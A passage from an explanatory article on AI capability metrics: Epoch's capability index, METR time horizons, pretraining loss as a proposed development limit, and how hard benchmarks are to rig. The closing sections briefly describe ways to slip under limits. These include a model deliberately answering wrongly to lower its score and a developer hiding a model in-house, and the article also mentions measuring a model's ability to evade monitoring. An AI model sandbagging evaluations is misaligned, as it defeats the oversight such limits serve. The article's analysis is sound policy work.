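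$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{new}}^2},$$

where the two terms are the estimate's uncertainty before and after. An interval of 3.2 points either way corresponds to a $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ of 1.95. If the new data narrowed it to 2.5 points either way, revisions would have a standard deviation of 1.2, and a move of three points would be a surprise. If the new data halved the interval, the standard deviation would be 1.7, and three points would be less unusual. One revision, rounded to whole points and noticed because it was large, isn't enough to show that the intervals are too narrow. Epoch AI could settle the matter by publishing every past value of the index and counting how often later estimates fell outside the range that this formula allows.

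Comparing ECI scores from different calculations can mislead readers. On October 23, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an ECI of 166, the same score Lee had given GPT-6 Astra. A reader who compared the two figures would conclude that Google had caught up, but in the October calculation Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind GPT-6 Astra.

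## Reading trends and setting thresholds on the number

Suppose the best AI model scores 130 on an index in the first year, then 140, 150 and 160 in the next three. This is steady progress only if ten points mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Applying any increasing function to the scores keeps the AI models in the same order, but some of these functions turn the straight trend into a curve.

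| Year | Score $s$ | $2^{(s-130)/5}$ | $\sqrt{s-130}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 140 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 150 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 160 | 64 | 5.5 |

The exponential version of the score gains 3, then 12, then 48, so AI progress seems to be accelerating. Progress seems to be slowing down with the square-root version, whose yearly gains shrink from 3.2 to 1.0. Only stretching and shifting the scale preserves every comparison between gains, so claims about faster or slower progress need an interval scale.

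Checking whether an AI model has passed a threshold requires only the order of scores, so a model that has passed 150 on the original scale has also passed 16 on the exponential one. But predicting when a model will reach a threshold requires meaningful intervals between scores. If we assume next year's gain will equal last year's, the predicted score is 170 on the original scale. The same assumption on the exponential scale gives 112, which corresponds to only 164 on the original.

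### The argument that AI capability has no good y-axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI provides the intervals that such claims need. Getting from a score to a capability takes two steps, first from the score to whatever the test measures, then from that to what people care about. Both steps usually preserve the order of the scores, even if they are imprecise. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. But nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better, because that would require both steps to be almost as exact as a physical law.

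In the ECI, the first step depends on the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% equals one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% equals two. As Lewis points out, Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, and it fitted the scores about as well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.87 for both. Yet the two can produce different trends. If the best AI models of four successive years score 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% on that benchmark, the straight line gives equal gains, while the logistic curve gives gains of 0.62, 0.77 and 1.56 units.

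This matters less across many benchmarks, because an AI model near the ceiling on one is in the middle of the range on another. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, and notes that ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks.

The bigger worry is that the ECI uses the same curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching it. There is no obvious reason why score and capability should be related in the same way for chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks. Suppose AI progress is slowing, but each new benchmark separates AI models over a narrower range of ability. Scores could then rise as steadily as they would if progress were constant and the benchmarks' ranges stayed the same. These two cases can be distinguished only by assuming a shared curve. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the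 AI models.

In the comments, one reader asked for tests of this criticism and proposed three:

- Refit the ECI with other common curves and see whether the apparent speed-up in AI progress survives.
- Score each AI model only on benchmarks that are older than it is.
- Let a benchmark's slope differ between AI models released before it and after it.

Lewis guessed that the speed-up would persist with other curves and shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. On this view, that result would not confirm the speed-up, but if the speed-up disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it. These checks slightly favor the critic, but Lewis also suggested a fairer test: simulating benchmarks whose curves differ in shape. The criticism is serious if slight differences can produce a large false acceleration, but matters much less if that takes distortions far larger than any in the real data.

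Other commenters were less worried. One wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with the post. Another argued that scientists and engineers have always used imperfect measures and checked whether those measures predict some tangible outcome. This commenter recommended asking narrower questions than how capable an AI model is.

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, but other things people care about need not change linearly with it. For example, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI also says the slope of an ECI trend has no meaning by itself, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

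The scale is designed to be linear only in the log-odds of success, so whether equal steps are equally impressive has to be checked empirically. One informal check suggested that they are not. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data had made the estimates for early models unreliable.

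### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the growth of the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. It describes this as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. If 5 ECI points always corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, the ECI and the number of doublings would accelerate by the same percentage on the same date. The percentages and dates differ, so either the estimates are imprecise or the number of ECI points per doubling has changed.

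Lewis suspects that both accelerations come partly from the tests. In 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. In the ECI's data, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. METR's collection also combines two different sets of tests, one of very short software tasks and one of longer tasks, and scores start to rise faster at about the point where AI models move from the first set to the second. The two measures may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since the ECI could have correctly adjusted for steeper benchmarks.

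Epoch AI also looked at other metrics and found an acceleration in three that were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, but not in WeirdML. This could mean that progress did speed up, but mainly on the kinds of task developers had targeted. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

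Looking at each developer separately gives better evidence. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. The slope of Anthropic's ECI trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. If steeper benchmarks alone had caused the 2024 change, they should have raised the slope for both companies. A shift in the benchmarks towards reasoning is harder to rule out, because it would have favoured whichever company had reasoning models first.

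Forecasts depend on why progress sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. nostalgebraist asks whether the increase is instead the reasoning speed-up of 2024 reaching Anthropic late. A one-off gain from a new training method gives less reason to expect further acceleration than AI that speeds up its own development.

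### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon measures AI models in the working time of skilled humans, a unit from outside the benchmarks. Results for one AI model therefore don't affect another's value, and a regulator could explain an eight-hour limit to people who don't know item response theory.

But equal gains in hours aren't necessarily equal gains in capability. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the gain of 426 is larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it is 1.3, or about 6.5 ECI points at the conversion rate from the index's launch.

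Lewis prefers doublings because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. A child who has not memorised the multiplication tables may take many times as long as an adult to work out one product, but we wouldn't say the adult is that many times better at mathematics. On this view, exponential growth in time horizons is compatible with steady growth in capability.

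The level of a time horizon also depends on whose working time METR uses. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code. If the same ratio held for every task, timing the engineers instead would turn a ten-hour horizon into a one-hour horizon, but the horizon would still double at the same rate. The choice of whom to time therefore affects trends less than thresholds. However, reading a trend requires assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, which Fithian found is not true between 2 and 30 minutes.

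Time horizons can also violate monotonicity, falling when a model's results improve. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowered its estimated time horizon by about 25%. This happens because one curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Perfect results on short tasks make the best-fitting curve steeper, so it drops to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length. In principle, a developer could get under a time-horizon limit by making its AI model better at short tasks.

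Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue and employment the least bad option, because people care about them directly. They are still risky to extrapolate. One commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue continued on its current trend, it would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure for limits on AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for tracking how well an AI model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. Text comes in short pieces called tokens. If the AI model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

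$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

*Perplexity* is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so a lower value of either means better prediction. Pachocki proposes "common limits" on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

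The trend in loss looks quite different from the trends in the ECI and time horizons. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. There was no comparable change in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart.

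Much of the progress in between came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers and actions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply of December 4, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss measured after pretraining misses this progress. The table shows figures from the reply, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

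| AI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 and o3 are the most troublesome pair for a limit on loss alone. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. No change of scale can fix this, because loss and the capability score rank the two AI models in opposite orders. A limit on loss could still reasonably serve as an early warning. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast how strong an AI model will be after pretraining, and GPT-4.5 might have scored far higher with o3's later training. Pachocki also asked for limits on other measurements, so the example doesn't refute the whole proposal.

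*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) summarises two other objections from Kaplan. First, developers could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing the training setup so that the measured loss gets worse but the AI model does not. Second, a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended AI behaviour. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's related warning that developers held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

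Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two AI models give the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.69, which is inside Pachocki's window even though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference.

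Kaplan proposes keeping pretraining loss but adding three measurements: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall capability would cover the gains from reinforcement learning, while the other two are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent. But a capability index is not a fixed standard either. If the limit had been an ECI of 168, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed it when its estimate rose from 166 to 169.

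### When the score becomes a target

A benchmark score is good evidence of ability as long as whatever raises the score also raises the ability. Once a ranking brings customers, a developer has a reason to train on the benchmark, which can raise the score without improving much else. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the ECI overestimate some AI models. The aggregation rule affects how much of this training a developer needs to reach first place.

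Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat benchmark rigging as bribery in an election. Each task is a voter, and the developer bribes voters to rank its AI model higher. The researchers assume that training on a task puts the model first on that task and leaves its other results and all rival models unchanged. For each model, they calculate the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on for it to rank first overall.

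The four rules compared are the arithmetic mean, the median, the mean win rate and pairwise majority. In the running example with guess-corrected scores, the weak AI model D needs a perfect score on only one benchmark, P, to lead under the mean or the median, but it has to train on two benchmarks to lead under the mean win rate or pairwise majority.

The study used two real collections, MMLU (22 AI models) and BBH (4,507 AI models). The table shows how many tasks the median AI model would need.

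| Collection | Rule | Tasks needed | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | Arithmetic mean | 16 | 28% |
| | Mean win rate | 44.5 | 78% |
| BBH (24 tasks) | Arithmetic mean | 13 | 54% |
| | Median | 12 | 50% |
| | Pairwise majority | 12 | 50% |
| | Mean win rate | 22 | 92% |

A rough calculation explains why the win rate is so much harder to manipulate. Suppose the leader's average is $L$, the target's is $t$, and training raises the target to the maximum of 1 on a share $q$ of the tasks. To catch up, it needs

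$$q \geq \frac{L - t}{1 - t}.$$

If the leader's average score is 0.77 and the target's is 0.50, the target has to train on 54% of the tasks to overtake the leader. If the averages are win rates in a large table, the leader might beat 95% of its rivals on a typical task and the target 50%, so the target would have to train on 90% of the tasks. The share is higher because the leader's win rate is much closer to the maximum than its score is. Under pairwise majority, the target always overtakes the leader if it comes first on just over half the tasks.

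Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate. This result offers little protection in practice because a developer doesn't need the cheapest set and good approximate methods exist.

The figures depend on the study's assumptions. If training lifted D only just past the best existing score on each chosen benchmark, D would need two benchmarks under the mean as well. Training on one MMLU subject may help with others, so the study may overstate how many subjects a developer needs to train on. The medians describe middling models, and a model already close to first place could need far fewer tasks. The study also keeps the list of rivals fixed, so it leaves out the possibility of entering a weak model to lower a competitor's win rate.

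A limit on development reverses the incentive, because a developer near the limit wants a low score. The study doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that manipulation never lowers a result. Lowering a score is probably easier than raising it, because an AI model can always give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly. A developer might also avoid a limit on the ECI by keeping an AI model in-house and publishing fewer than four informative results, since the model would then have no ECI.
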